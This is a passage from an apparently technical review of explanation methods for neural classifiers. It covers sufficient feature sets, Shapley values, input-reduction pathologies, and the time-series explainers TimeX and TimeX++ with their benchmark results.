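| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks. Its explanations were larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. The sets are still large. A set of 225 pixels is more than a quarter of the 784 in an MNIST digit, and it protects only against changes of up to 0.05 per pixel.

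Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first verified explanations for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) instead uses a single solver call per explanation, but its running time grows faster than VeriX's as networks get deeper. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) handles much larger models than earlier methods for the same task, but still describes verification as limited for state-of-the-art models. For now, someone explaining a large modern network will probably have to settle for a sampled guarantee.

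### How hard is it to find a small sufficient set?

Finding an abductive explanation from which no feature can be dropped takes one solver call per feature. Finding the smallest one is harder. Ignatiev and colleagues note that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, where Σ₂ᴾ is a class that computer scientists believe is larger than NP, and the number of solver calls can grow exponentially.

Dropping features one at a time works because keeping more features can never weaken a guarantee that covers every replacement. It can weaken one that covers only most replacements. Consider a lender's model with two yes-or-no inputs, which approves an application if the score is above 0.5:

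| x1 | x2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | refuse |

The applicant has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. If we replace both inputs with coin flips, the model approves three times out of four. If we keep x2 and replace only x1, it approves half the time. If we require approval at least 70% of the time, the empty set passes but {x2} fails, so testing one removal at a time no longer proves that a set is minimal.

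Macdonald and colleagues show how hard the "most replacements" version is in general. They consider logical circuits, which fairly small neural networks can represent, and replace the features outside the chosen set with coin flips. Deciding whether some set of at most k features preserves the output with probability at least δ is NP^PP-complete for any 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. Roughly, the NP part is the search for a set, and the PP part is the counting needed to check it.

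Approximating the smallest set of features is also hard in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. Keeping every feature already gives a set within a factor of d.

The proof builds a circuit that outputs 1 if a logical formula is true or every input in a long separate block is 1. If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing a limited number of inputs is enough to keep the output at 1 with high probability. If no assignment does, the output is 1 only when every input in the block is 1, so nearly the whole block has to be fixed. A good approximation algorithm could distinguish these cases and so decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

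These results concern worst-case circuits, and trained networks may be easier. They still explain why practical methods, including the one from Macdonald and colleagues, rely on heuristics.

### Can Shapley values mislead about sufficiency?

In work on abductive explanations, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the lending example, x1 = 1 guarantees approval whatever x2 is, but x2 = 1 alone does not guarantee approval. The only minimal sufficient set is {x1}, so x2 is irrelevant.

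The Shapley values give the opposite result. When coin flips replace the missing inputs, the average score is 0.625 if the model receives neither input, 0.55 with x1, 0.475 with x2, and 0.55 with both. Adding x1 first lowers the score by 0.075 and adding it second raises it by 0.075, so the Shapley value of x1 is 0. Adding x2 first lowers the score by 0.15 and adding it second changes nothing, so the Shapley value of x2 is −0.075.

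Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Critics can point out that the feature that determines the decision gets a value of 0, so a user who reads 0 as "irrelevant" will look at the wrong features. Defenders can reply that Shapley values are meant to divide up the difference between this applicant's score and the average, not to show what guarantees approval.

Some of the conflict comes from whether the Shapley values describe the model's score or its decision. If v records the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, x1 gets 3/8 and x2 gets −1/8. x1 now ranks first, but x2 still has a nonzero value because x2 = 1 makes approval less likely while x1 is unknown. That may be useful to know, but it has no bearing on whether x1 is enough for approval. The defence seems right about what Shapley values mean, but the critics also seem right that an applicant who wants to know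 what secured the loan shouldn't be given them.

### Keeping the label while losing the meaning

A set can satisfy one of these definitions and still make no sense as a reason. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text as long as the prediction stayed the same, a procedure they call input reduction. One model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" After input reduction cut the question to "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

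On average, questions about paragraphs and questions about pictures both shrank to 2.3 words. In a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence shrank to 1.5 words. When people answered the shortened questions, their score on the paragraph questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same thing in image classifiers. They kept the 5% of pixels that best supported each prediction on CIFAR-10 and set the rest to zero. A ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate on these images, the same as on complete ones, and slightly more confident. With a random 5% of pixels, it was no more accurate than guessing. Four people shown the selected pixels averaged 19.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

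On ImageNet, about 9% of an image's pixels were enough, on average, for the classifier to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for traffic lights, they were in the sky.

### A failed explanation or a flawed model?

One reading is that the explanation failed. An image with 95% of its pixels missing is so far from the training data that the network's confidence may have little to do with why it classified the original correctly. A model that must always answer will give a default answer when the question is almost empty. If that default matches the original answer, any leftover word will look sufficient. The 2018 method for finding sufficient subsets avoids this by returning nothing when the fully masked input already passes the threshold.

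A result from Feng and colleagues supports this reading. After they trained their models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, but the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". So training can change the explanation a lot while barely affecting accuracy, although similar accuracy doesn't prove that the model handles ordinary questions in the same way.

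The other reading is that the explanation accurately showed a flaw in the model. Carter and colleagues argue that if a network relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful method "should output these nonsensical rationales", and that a method biased towards sensible-looking ones would mislead its users. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels, and these reached about the same accuracy as networks trained on whole images. They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that a classifier can use.

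This experiment is weaker than it looks. The selection favours pixels that support the original network's prediction, so their positions alone may reveal the class (a form of label leakage), and a new network could learn to classify images from those positions. One ResNet18 classified the subsets chosen with it with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained on whole images reached only 25.8% on the same subsets. Label leakage might also explain this poor transfer, which Carter and colleagues instead take as a sign that different networks rely on different patterns.

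Their better evidence is that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the network was less confident about them, which should have made the subsets larger. Subset size therefore seems to reflect something about how the network treats the complete image.

Both readings can be partly right, because a sufficient set supports only a narrow claim. The word "did" was enough for the Tesla answer once the other words were gone, but that doesn't show that the model relied on "did" when it had the whole question. A stricter definition would help by requiring the answer to stay the same under many different replacements for the other words, which few one-word questions would satisfy.

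The early steps of a reduction are more convincing evidence of a fault in the model than the last ones. In another example from Feng and colleagues, a paragraph says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the reduction removes "Broncos" first. The model still gives the Broncos' location with about the same confidence, although no reader could now tell which team the question is about. Feng and colleagues blame the model for this, and the case is fairly strong because the question is still close to an ordinary one. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be a cleaner test, because the question would be normal and its true answer would change. If the model's answer stayed the same, an unfamiliar input could not be the reason.

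## Should an explanation match the model's hidden representation as well as its label?

A question cut down to the single word "did" can keep its predicted answer while the network's internal activations change a great deal. Requirements about labels and scores don't cover such changes. Queen and colleagues think an explanation should take them into account.

Most perturbation methods look for a perturbation P such that F(G(P(x))) ≈ F(G(x)), where G is the encoder and F is the predictor. Queen and colleagues argue that one output is too little evidence of how a model behaves. They point to knowledge distillation, in which a student network often learns to match its teacher at several layers. TimeX has a stricter requirement that a surrogate match distances between hidden representations as well as predictions, which they call model behaviour consistency.

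### Explaining a sensor recording

TimeX explains classifiers of time series, such as heart traces or readings from a boiler. Their predictions are harder to explain than those of photograph classifiers, partly because few people can check a highlighted stretch of a sensor recording by eye. Time series also have many features. For example, 31 measurements taken hourly over 48 hours give 1,488 features for a single patient. And a reading may matter only in context. A trading rule that sells just after a price peak needs three consecutive prices to detect the peak, so no single price explains the decision.

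Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted image masks to time series. Their method, Dynamask, replaces a reading using values from nearby times. For example, a three-step moving average replaces the 8 in the sequence 2, 8, 2 with a 4, which reduces the spike but keeps some of the local level.

Dynamask fits a new mask to each recording. For a classifier, it minimises the cross-entropy between the original and perturbed predictions. Its area penalty and its search for the smallest mask that preserves the prediction both come from extremal perturbations. An optional third term penalises jumps between neighbouring mask values, so that the important readings form continuous stretches.

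In one test, a hidden process determined which sensor influenced the label at each moment, so exactly a third of the readings mattered. Dynamask marked 32% of them as important. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the real one, marked 87%.

### How TimeX builds an explanation

Unlike Dynamask, TimeX learns from a whole dataset. It trains a mask generator, an encoder and a predictor together. The generator takes a complete recording and returns the probability p of keeping each reading, which also serves as that reading's attribution.

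After training, TimeX explains a new recording in a single pass. On a dataset of physical activities, it took 580 seconds to train and about one second to explain the whole test set. Dynamask needed no training but took 102 seconds for the same test set. On an epilepsy dataset with a larger test set, TimeX was faster even counting its training time.

Two penalties shape the probabilities. One discourages jumps between neighbouring times. The other adds, for each reading,

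p · ln(p/r) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

where r is a number the user chooses, usually 0.5. At r = 0.5 this penalty is 0 when p = 0.5 and 0.69 when p is 0 or 1. It therefore doesn't favour small masks as such, since keeping every reading costs as much as dropping every reading. It pulls each probability towards one half unless the other losses give a reason to move it.

During training, TimeX draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities. Such a hard mask has no useful gradient, so TimeX uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the hard mask when computing the output but treats it as continuous when computing the gradient. In a transformer, the mask can switch off attention to the dropped readings. Otherwise, TimeX replaces them with random values that have the usual mean and variance for that sensor and time.

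TimeX copies the original encoder's weights into a second encoder, then fine-tunes the second encoder and a predictor for it on masked recordings. It doesn't give masked recordings to the original network during training because they would be out-of-distribution inputs for that network.

The surrogate's representations can also be used to group similar explanations. TimeX learns "landmarks", points in the representation space that each stand for a common type of explanation. On heart traces, groups built around landmarks matched the diagnoses somewhat better than groups from a standard clustering method, though both matched only loosely.

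### What matching distances requires

Let z_i be the original encoder's representation of recording i, and z′_i the surrogate's representation of the masked recording. For a batch of N recordings, the representation loss is

(1/N²) · Σ_i Σ_j [ s(z_i, z_j) − s(z′_i, z′_j) ]²

Queen and colleagues use cosine similarity for s, though any distance would work. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

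Suppose the original representations of three recordings are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The similarities are 0.8 for the first and second, 0 for the first and third, and 0.6 for the second and third. If the surrogate rotates all three vectors by 90 degrees, the similarities don't change, so the loss is 0. If it moves only the second vector, to (0.6, 0.8), two of the similarities are off by 0.2. The sum counts each pair twice, so the loss is 4 × 0.04 / 9, or about 0.018.

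Queen and colleagues want this flexibility. They argue that forcing z′_i to equal z_i would stop the surrogate from learning useful features of the explanations that the original space doesn't contain.

The two networks that implement the toy rule show what the loss can detect. Network A's representation is (x1, the larger of x2 and x3), and network B's is (x1, x2 + x3). A mask that keeps x1 and x2 and sets x3 to zero turns the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) into the same masked input, (1, 1, 0). Any surrogate must therefore give them the same representation, with a similarity of 1.

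For network A, the original similarity is also 1, so the loss is 0. For network B, the original representations are (1, 2) and (1, 1), whose similarity is 0.949, so the loss is above 0. Fine-tuning cannot remove that error unless the masks change. A method that matches only labels would accept these masks for both networks, but keeping x3 for network B would lower TimeX's loss.

A weakness of the loss is that it depends partly on the scale at which a network stores a quantity, which needn't reflect how much the quantity matters. In the same example, suppose network B stored 10 · (x2 + x3) instead, and its predictor divided by ten. Its outputs and its use of the inputs would be the same, but the original similarity would be 0.999 and dropping x3 would incur almost no loss. The loss also depends on which layer the user treats as the end of the encoder.

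### The label loss

The definition of model behaviour consistency requires the surrogate's prediction for each recording to be close to the original's. But the label loss printed in the paper compares pairs, like the representation loss. With q_i for the original's class probabilities, q′_i for the surrogate's, and JS for the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure of the gap between two distributions), it is

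Σ_i Σ_j [ JS(q_i, q_j) − JS(q′_i, q′_j) ]²

This is weaker than the definition. If the original gives two recordings the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), a surrogate that gives (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2) has a loss of 0 even though both of its labels are wrong. The representation loss wouldn't necessarily correct the labels, because distances between recordings don't determine each recording's class.

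TimeX's formula may be a misprint or a loose description of the code. *TIMEX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports using the same divergence as TimeX, but its formula compares the two predictions for each recording directly. Anyone reimplementing TimeX should probably compare them directly too.

### The benchmark

Queen and colleagues built four artificial datasets by planting signals in background noise, so they knew which readings determined each class. They also used heart traces (ECGs) from 47 people, with normal beats and two kinds of conduction fault. Cardiologists diagnose these faults from the QRS complex, the sharp deflection as the heart's main chambers contract, so the team treated its location as the correct explanation. They scored explanations only for abnormal beats, because it is less clear what counts as evidence that a beat is normal.

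The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of selected readings that belong to the true signal, and recall is the share of the true signal that has been selected. If two of four readings belong to the true signal and a method ranks them first and third, precision is 1 after the first reading is selected and 2/3 after the third, so the AUPRC is about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the proportion of readings that belong to the true signal.

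| Dataset | What determines the class | TimeX | Integrated gradients | Dynamask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | Spikes up or down, every 10 or 17 steps | 0.832 | 0.752 | 0.220 |
| SeqComb-UV | Two rising or falling stretches in one sensor | 0.712 | 0.576 | 0.442 |
| SeqComb-MV | The same, spread over four sensors | 0.688 | 0.330 | 0.314 |
| LowVar | Which of two sensors has a calm stretch, and at what level | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.139 |
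| ECG | Normal beat or conduction fault | 0.472 | 0.418 | 0.328 |

TimeX did best on four of the five datasets and tied on LowVar. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) still use the benchmark in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, where they treat TimeX as the strongest earlier method. The networks in the table are transformers, and the results vary with the architecture. With an LSTM, an older recurrent design, TimeX again did best on the heart traces but failed to converge on SeqComb-MV, where it scored 0.130.

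A high score shows that an explanation found the signal in the data. But as *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) points out, a model may not use the signal that the experimenters planted. Queen and colleagues reduce this risk by designing the data to avoid shortcuts and checking that the classifiers are accurate. Still, in FreqShapes two neighbouring spikes are enough to determine both the direction and the spacing, but the answer key lists every spike. On the heart traces, the score measures agreement with cardiologists, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

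### What the ablation supports

Queen and colleagues also retrained TimeX with parts removed or replaced. The contrastive version replaces distance matching with SimCLR, a standard loss that pulls the surrogate's representation of each masked recording towards the original model's representation of the same recording and away from those of other recordings. The table gives the AUPRC.

| Version | ECG | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV |
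|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.472 | 0.832 | 0.688 |
| Label matching alone | 0.370 | 0.263 | 0.079 |
| Representation matching alone | 0.162 | 0.232 | 0.076 |
| Contrastive alignment instead of distance matching | 0.477 | 0.701 | 0.665 |
| Continuous masks | 0.401 | 0.670 | 0.569 |

Matching both the label and the hidden representation beat matching either one alone on all three datasets, by a wide margin on the artificial ones. This is good evidence that matching the representation helps TimeX. But matching the representation alone came last every time, so it can't replace matching the label. The evidence for matching distances in particular is mixed, since contrastive alignment did about as well as distance matching on the heart traces and clearly worse on FreqShapes.

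Each loss alone scores near 0.08 on SeqComb-MV, which is not far above chance because the planted stretches fill only 2.5% to 5% of the readings. It isn't clear why, but the masks may have stayed almost flat. AUR, another measure from Dynamask, averages recall over all score thresholds, and a mask with 0.5 everywhere gets an AUR of 0.5. The single-loss versions scored between 0.48 and 0.59. If a fine-tuned surrogate still works with a random half of the readings, neither loss pushes the mask probabilities far from one half.

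The label-only version is also a poor stand-in for the methods that Queen and colleagues criticise. Those methods run perturbed inputs through the original network, whereas the label-only version trains a surrogate, possibly with a label loss that allows classes to be swapped. TimeX++ requires the original network to keep its prediction on generated inputs, but it doesn't match hidden representations. It later scored 0.660 on the same heart traces, so a method can score well without such matching.

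This benchmark also can't measure whether an explanation reflects a model's internal states, because its correct answers come from the data or from cardiology and are the same for every network. It would score explanations of networks A and B against the same answers, even though TimeX is supposed to treat the two networks differently. Testing the central claim would require pairs of networks with the same outputs and known internal differences.

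### Access to the model

Liu and colleagues correctly object that TimeX treats the model as a white box, requiring its architecture and weights, and many users have neither. Queen and colleagues themselves list the related limitation that TimeX has to train a second model about as large as the original.

Matching a model's hidden representation requires access to its internal states. A developer debugging a network has that access, but a borrower or an outside auditor usually doesn't and so can't use TimeX. This requirement limits who can use the method but doesn't affect whether its explanations are right.

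### Can the mask give the label away?

Liu and colleagues' second, more serious objection is that the generator and the surrogate train together, so they could learn a code for the label. In a simplified version of their example, every reading is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 if the tenth reading is positive and 0 otherwise. A good explanation keeps the tenth reading. But the generator receives the whole recording, so it could instead keep some reading equal to −1 whenever the label is 1, and some reading equal to 1 whenever the label is 0. The surrogate could then recover the label every time from a reading that had no effect on the label.

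This is a form of label leakage, and the label loss doesn't prevent it. Matching representations helps somewhat, because a code for the label can't reproduce varied distances among recordings of the same class. It helps less if the original's representations cluster tightly by class, since the label alone then determines most of the distances. Drawing masks at random and penalising jumps should also make elaborate codes harder to learn.

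The evidence that TimeX leaks in practice is weak. Liu and colleagues attribute TimeX's wide error bars in one experiment to leakage, but error bars can be wide for many reasons. The full method's scores of 0.69 to 0.87 on the artificial datasets are evidence against leakage, because masks that only encoded the label would not be expected to fall on the planted signals. Leakage is more plausible for the near-chance masks from label matching alone, but failed training could also explain them. The surrogate's accuracy in those runs would help distinguish the two.

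One might test for leakage by training a classifier on the masks without the readings. Above-chance accuracy would not necessarily indicate leakage, though. In LowVar the class depends partly on which sensor has the calm stretch, so even a perfect mask narrows four classes to two.

### Does the surrogate explain the original?

Liu and colleagues also argue that consistent behaviour in the retrained model may not mean a consistent explanation. In *ShapeX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise explainers that train proxy models, because these can pick up associations between parts of the input and the prediction without showing that those parts caused the prediction.

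In the example of the two matching coins, the original model outputs x1 and ignores x2, which always equals x1. If a mask keeps only x2, a surrogate can learn to read x2 and reproduce every prediction and every distance exactly. The mask then correctly identifies a feature that carries the information, but not the one the original model uses. Conditional replacement has the same problem, except that here the surrogate learns to recover x1 from x2 during training instead of someone filling it in.

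The natural way to check an explanation is to change the readings it highlights and see how the original model's output changes. Queen and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing the lowest-ranked readings instead and measuring how well the original classifier still performed. TimeX matched or beat Dynamask on three real datasets, with its clearest lead on boiler faults. Queen and colleagues suggest that TimeX did better because Dynamask considers only changes in the predicted labels, but this experiment can't establish the reason because the two methods differ in too many other ways.

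Liu and colleagues replaced the top 10% of readings instead. The table gives the original classifier's performance when average values are the replacement, and lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Random choice | Dynamask | TimeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 0.979 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Epilepsy | 0.939 | 0.816 | 0.852 |
| Boiler faults | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.563 |
| Wafer sensors | 0.993 | 0.488 | 0.463 |
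| Freezer sensors | 0.772 | 0.452 | 0.469 |

TimeX's masks clearly pick out readings that the original model depends on, so they explain more than the surrogate. But except on the boiler data, they do no better overall than Dynamask's masks, which are made without hidden representations. The results Liu and colleagues report for replacing readings with zeros are harder to trust, because TimeX's entries for the wafer and freezer data are identical to four decimal places, including the error.

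Jang and colleagues' results are less favourable. They tested explanations of a recurrent network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They removed readings one at a time, in order of importance, and added up the size of every change in the prediction. After 50 removals the total was 0.064 for TimeX, 0.052 for Dynamask and 0.342 for integrated gradients. Part of the gap arises because a method can raise its total by finding readings that count against the prediction as well as those that support it, while training a mask to preserve the prediction does little to make it keep the opposing readings. When they removed the 20% of readings ranked most important all at once, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same for all three methods.

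Queen and colleagues could reply that these tests give the original network unfamiliar inputs, which TimeX was designed to avoid. That objection is fair, but it weakens their own occlusion results just as much.

The copied weights provide a better reply. In the coin example, the copy begins by using x1 and ignoring x2, so a mask that keeps x1 works immediately, while a mask that keeps only x2 works after the copy has learned to use x2. Training should therefore favour the feature that the original uses, at least if the fine-tuning is light. Fine-tuning lasted 5 passes through the data on the heart traces but 50 or 100 on the artificial datasets, which gives the copy more time to drift from the original. Comparing the masks from a copied surrogate with those from one trained from scratch would show how much the copied weights help.

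## Can a perturbation be both realistic and label-preserving?

An exact copy of the input is realistic and keeps its label, but it doesn't show which parts of the input matter because nothing has been removed. A useful perturbation has to remove part of the input, fill the gaps with realistic data, and keep the prediction because of what remains. TimeX++, Liu and colleagues' successor to TimeX, uses a trained generator to try to produce such perturbations.

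### The information bottleneck

Liu and colleagues start from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what matters for a task. With X as the recording, X′ as the readings that the explanation keeps, and Y as the label, the best explanation maximises

I(X′; Y) − α · I(X; X′)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. The first term rewards an explanation for containing information about the label, the second penalises it for containing information about the recording, and α sets the balance between them.

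The penalty depends on the number of bits rather than the number of readings. A continuous reading can carry an unlimited number of bits, so optimizing the objective may select a hundred yes-or-no readings over the one continuous reading that determines the label.

The more serious weakness is signalling. In the earlier example, the label is the sign of the tenth reading, but the mask keeps some −1 whenever the label is 1 and some 1 whenever the label is 0. Liu and colleagues assign this mask 1 bit, the same as a mask that keeps the tenth reading, which seems to ignore position. If the explanation also shows where the kept reading was, it reveals that reading's value and, through the code, the sign of the tenth, which makes about 2 bits. The mask that keeps the tenth reading would then score better.

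The signalling mask does score better if the label is harder to explain. Suppose the label depends on whether an even number of ten particular readings are positive. An honest explanation must keep all ten, which takes 10 bits. The code still takes only about 2 bits and reveals the label just as well, so it scores better under the objective for any positive α.

### Signalling through the mask

A mask can also reveal the label by position alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) analyses methods that train a selector, which picks features, together with a predictor, which guesses the label from them. A selector that has learned to recognise handwritten digits could keep one white pixel near the top for a 0, one slightly lower for a 1, and so on. The predictor then only has to learn which height goes with which digit.

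On MNIST, a single selected pixel gave 96.0% accuracy with the jointly trained predictor. With EVAL-X, a predictor trained separately on randomly masked digits, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about chance. Random masks carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from which pixels are selected.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the two sources of information. With M as the mask and C as the class,

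I(X′; C) = I(X′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | X′)

The first term on the right is what the kept values reveal about the class once the mask is known. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask adds once the perturbed input is known. If removed pixels get a reserved value that never occurs naturally, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the perturbed input, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. In the digit code, the kept pixel is always white, so its value reveals nothing, while the mask reveals about 3.3 bits, enough to identify one of ten equally common digits.

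The same paper fills gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring pixels to hide the mask's shape. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) object in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* that this doesn't work when the mask keeps very few features.

Besides leaking the label, a mask's choice of features can reveal the values of features left out, which *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines as feature leakage. For example, a mask that keeps the second reading only when the first is positive reveals the sign of the first. According to the paper, no known earlier method of this kind guarantees against misleading selections.

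Features can leak the label even without joint training. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that if a method uses the true label to choose features, those features can predict the label better than the whole input does. For example, if an untidy digit looks 60% like a 4 and 40% like a 9, a method given the label "4" can leave out the strokes that suggest a 9. TimeX++ computes its mask from the input alone, so the mask can't reveal more about the label than the input does, though it can still reveal more than the readings it keeps do.

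### How TimeX++ builds its inputs

TimeX++ processes each recording in four steps:

1. An extractor takes the recording X and returns a probability π of keeping each reading. TimeX++ draws a mask M of zeros and ones from these probabilities, as TimeX does.
2. Random noise b, with the usual mean and variance for each sensor and time, fills the gaps. The result is the reference, X_r = M·X + (1 − M)·b.
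3. A generator Ψ, a small neural network, takes the mask and the recording and returns a new recording, X̃ = Ψ(M, X).
4. The original classifier f, whose weights stay fixed, classifies X̃.

Training adjusts the extractor and the generator to minimise

L = L_LC + α · L_M + β · (L_KL + L_dr)

- **Label consistency, L_LC = JS(f(X), f(X̃)):** the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the classifier's outputs for the original and generated recordings.
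- **Mask penalty, L_M:** TimeX's penalties on the keeping probabilities and on jumps between neighbouring times.
- **Distribution match, L_KL = KL(P_X ‖ P_X̃):** the divergence between the distributions of original and generated recordings.
- **Reference distance, L_dr:** the average of (X̃ − X_r)² over all readings.

For example, take the recording (2, 8, 2), a mask that keeps only the middle reading, and noise values of 3 and 1. The reference is (3, 8, 1). If the generator returns (2.5, 7.5, 1.5), every reading differs from the reference by 0.5 and L_dr is 0.25.

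Because f stays fixed, it can't learn a code as a retrained predictor could. Liu and colleagues also present TimeX++ as a black-box method. It doesn't need to copy the classifier's architecture or weights, but training by gradient descent on L_LC requires gradients through f, not just its outputs.

Liu and colleagues' derivation of the mask penalty has a flaw. They first propose penalising the mask's size plus its entropy, which would push each probability of keeping an input towards 0 or 1. They then call this equivalent to TimeX's penalty, but that penalty contains the entropy with the opposite sign, so at their usual setting it favours probabilities away from 0 and 1.

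### Results on the benchmark

The table compares TimeX and TimeX++ on the datasets described earlier, using transformer classifiers. AUP averages precision and AUR averages recall over all score thresholds.

| Dataset | AUPRC: TimeX | AUPRC: TimeX++ | AUP: TimeX | AUP: TimeX++ | AUR: TimeX | AUR: TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.832 | 0.891 | 0.722 | 0.781 | 0.638 | 0.662 |
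| SeqComb-UV | 0.712 | 0.847 | 0.941 | 0.907 | 0.338 | 0.406 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.688 | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.878 | 0.387 | 0.391 |
| LowVar | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
| ECG | 0.472 | 0.660 | 0.566 | 0.726 | 0.446 | 0.460 |

TimeX++ has the best AUPRC on all five datasets. It loses to TimeX on AUP for SeqComb-UV and on AUR for LowVar. It also loses on AUR for SeqComb-MV to SGT + Grad, which scored 0.429 and trains the classifier itself to have clearer gradients.

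How far TimeX++ outperforms TimeX on ECG recordings depends heavily on the classifier. TimeX++ scored 0.651 and TimeX 0.606 with an LSTM, and they scored 0.673 and 0.640 with a convolutional network. The gap is larger with the transformer because TimeX scores unusually low there, while TimeX++ scores about the same with all three architectures. On FreqShapes with a convolutional network, integrated gradients beat both methods, scoring 0.991 to TimeX++'s 0.913.

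Liu and colleagues also repeated the test in which TimeX and Dynamask scored about the same, replacing the top-ranked 10% of readings with average values and measuring the original classifier's performance. With TimeX++'s ranking, performance fell to 0.717 on physical activity, 0.385 on boiler faults, 0.410 on wafer sensors and 0.379 on freezer sensors, lower than with either rival's ranking. On epilepsy it fell to 0.845, but Dynamask's ranking lowered it further, to 0.816. Some of TimeX++'s leads are small compared with the error bars, which reach 0.15 on the wafer data.

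The version that fills with zeros was already doubtful because it has duplicate entries for TimeX. Its entry for TimeX++ on boiler faults is also the same as its entry for Dynamask on epilepsy.

### Which loss terms matter

Liu and colleagues claim that their generated inputs are both realistic and label-preserving, and each property has its own loss term. They retrained TimeX++ with each term removed in turn, and the table gives the AUPRC.

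| Version | ECG | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.660 | 0.891 | 0.759 |
| No label consistency | 0.621 | 0.225 | 0.095 |
| No distribution match | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.748 |
| No reference distance | 0.152 | 0.194 | 0.069 |
| Continuous masks | 0.615 | 0.779 | 0.727 |

On heart traces, the score depends heavily on the reference distance and little on label consistency or the distribution match. On the artificial datasets, both the reference distance and label consistency are essential. The distribution match adds little on SeqComb-MV and somewhat more on FreqShapes. Generated inputs might be fairly realistic even without the distribution match, so its small contribution doesn't show that realism is unimportant.

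The label-consistency loss, L_LC, is the only loss that involves the classifier f. Without it, training gives the extractor no information about f, so the masks would be the same for any classifier trained on that data. Yet on the heart traces, the version without L_LC scored 0.621, well above TimeX's 0.472 and integrated gradients' 0.418. An explainer can evidently do very well on the heart traces without using the model, so a high score there is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

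The reference distance may explain how this happens. The generator doesn't receive the noise values, so its best guess for a removed reading is the average for that time, and its expected error is the variance at that time. The expected distance is therefore smallest when the readings kept are those that vary most across the dataset. If the heart traces are aligned on the beat, those are probably the readings around the QRS complex, which are also the ones marked as correct in the evaluation. The planted signals in the artificial datasets presumably start at different times in different recordings, so the variance at each time would no longer show where the signal is, which would explain why those scores collapse.

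### How realistic are the generated inputs?

Liu and colleagues used three measures to compare generated recordings with original ones. The results below include two of them, the KL divergence and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares two samples by the average similarity within and between them. Lower values are better for both measures. "Noise" means the noise-padded reference.

| Dataset | MMD: noise | MMD: TimeX++ | KL: noise | KL: TimeX++ |
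|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.289 | 0.096 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.498 | 0.060 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.721 | 0.038 |
| LowVar | 0.104 | 0.073 | 0.976 | 0.538 |

TimeX++ usually produces samples closer to the original data than the other methods do. On SeqComb-UV, however, plain noise padding has a much lower MMD than TimeX++, although it has the worst KL divergence of the four methods tested and also comes last on the third measure, the estimated likelihood of each recording under the original distribution. MMD is the more independent check, because TimeX++ trains on a KL term and so has some advantage on KL. On LowVar, TimeX++ improves only slightly on filling with averages, even on KL (0.538 against 0.571).

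All three measures assess whether generated recordings resemble the data, as a group or individually, but not whether the filled-in part depends on the right information. A generator that ignored the mask and copied its input would therefore get excellent scores.

### Can the generator supply the evidence itself?
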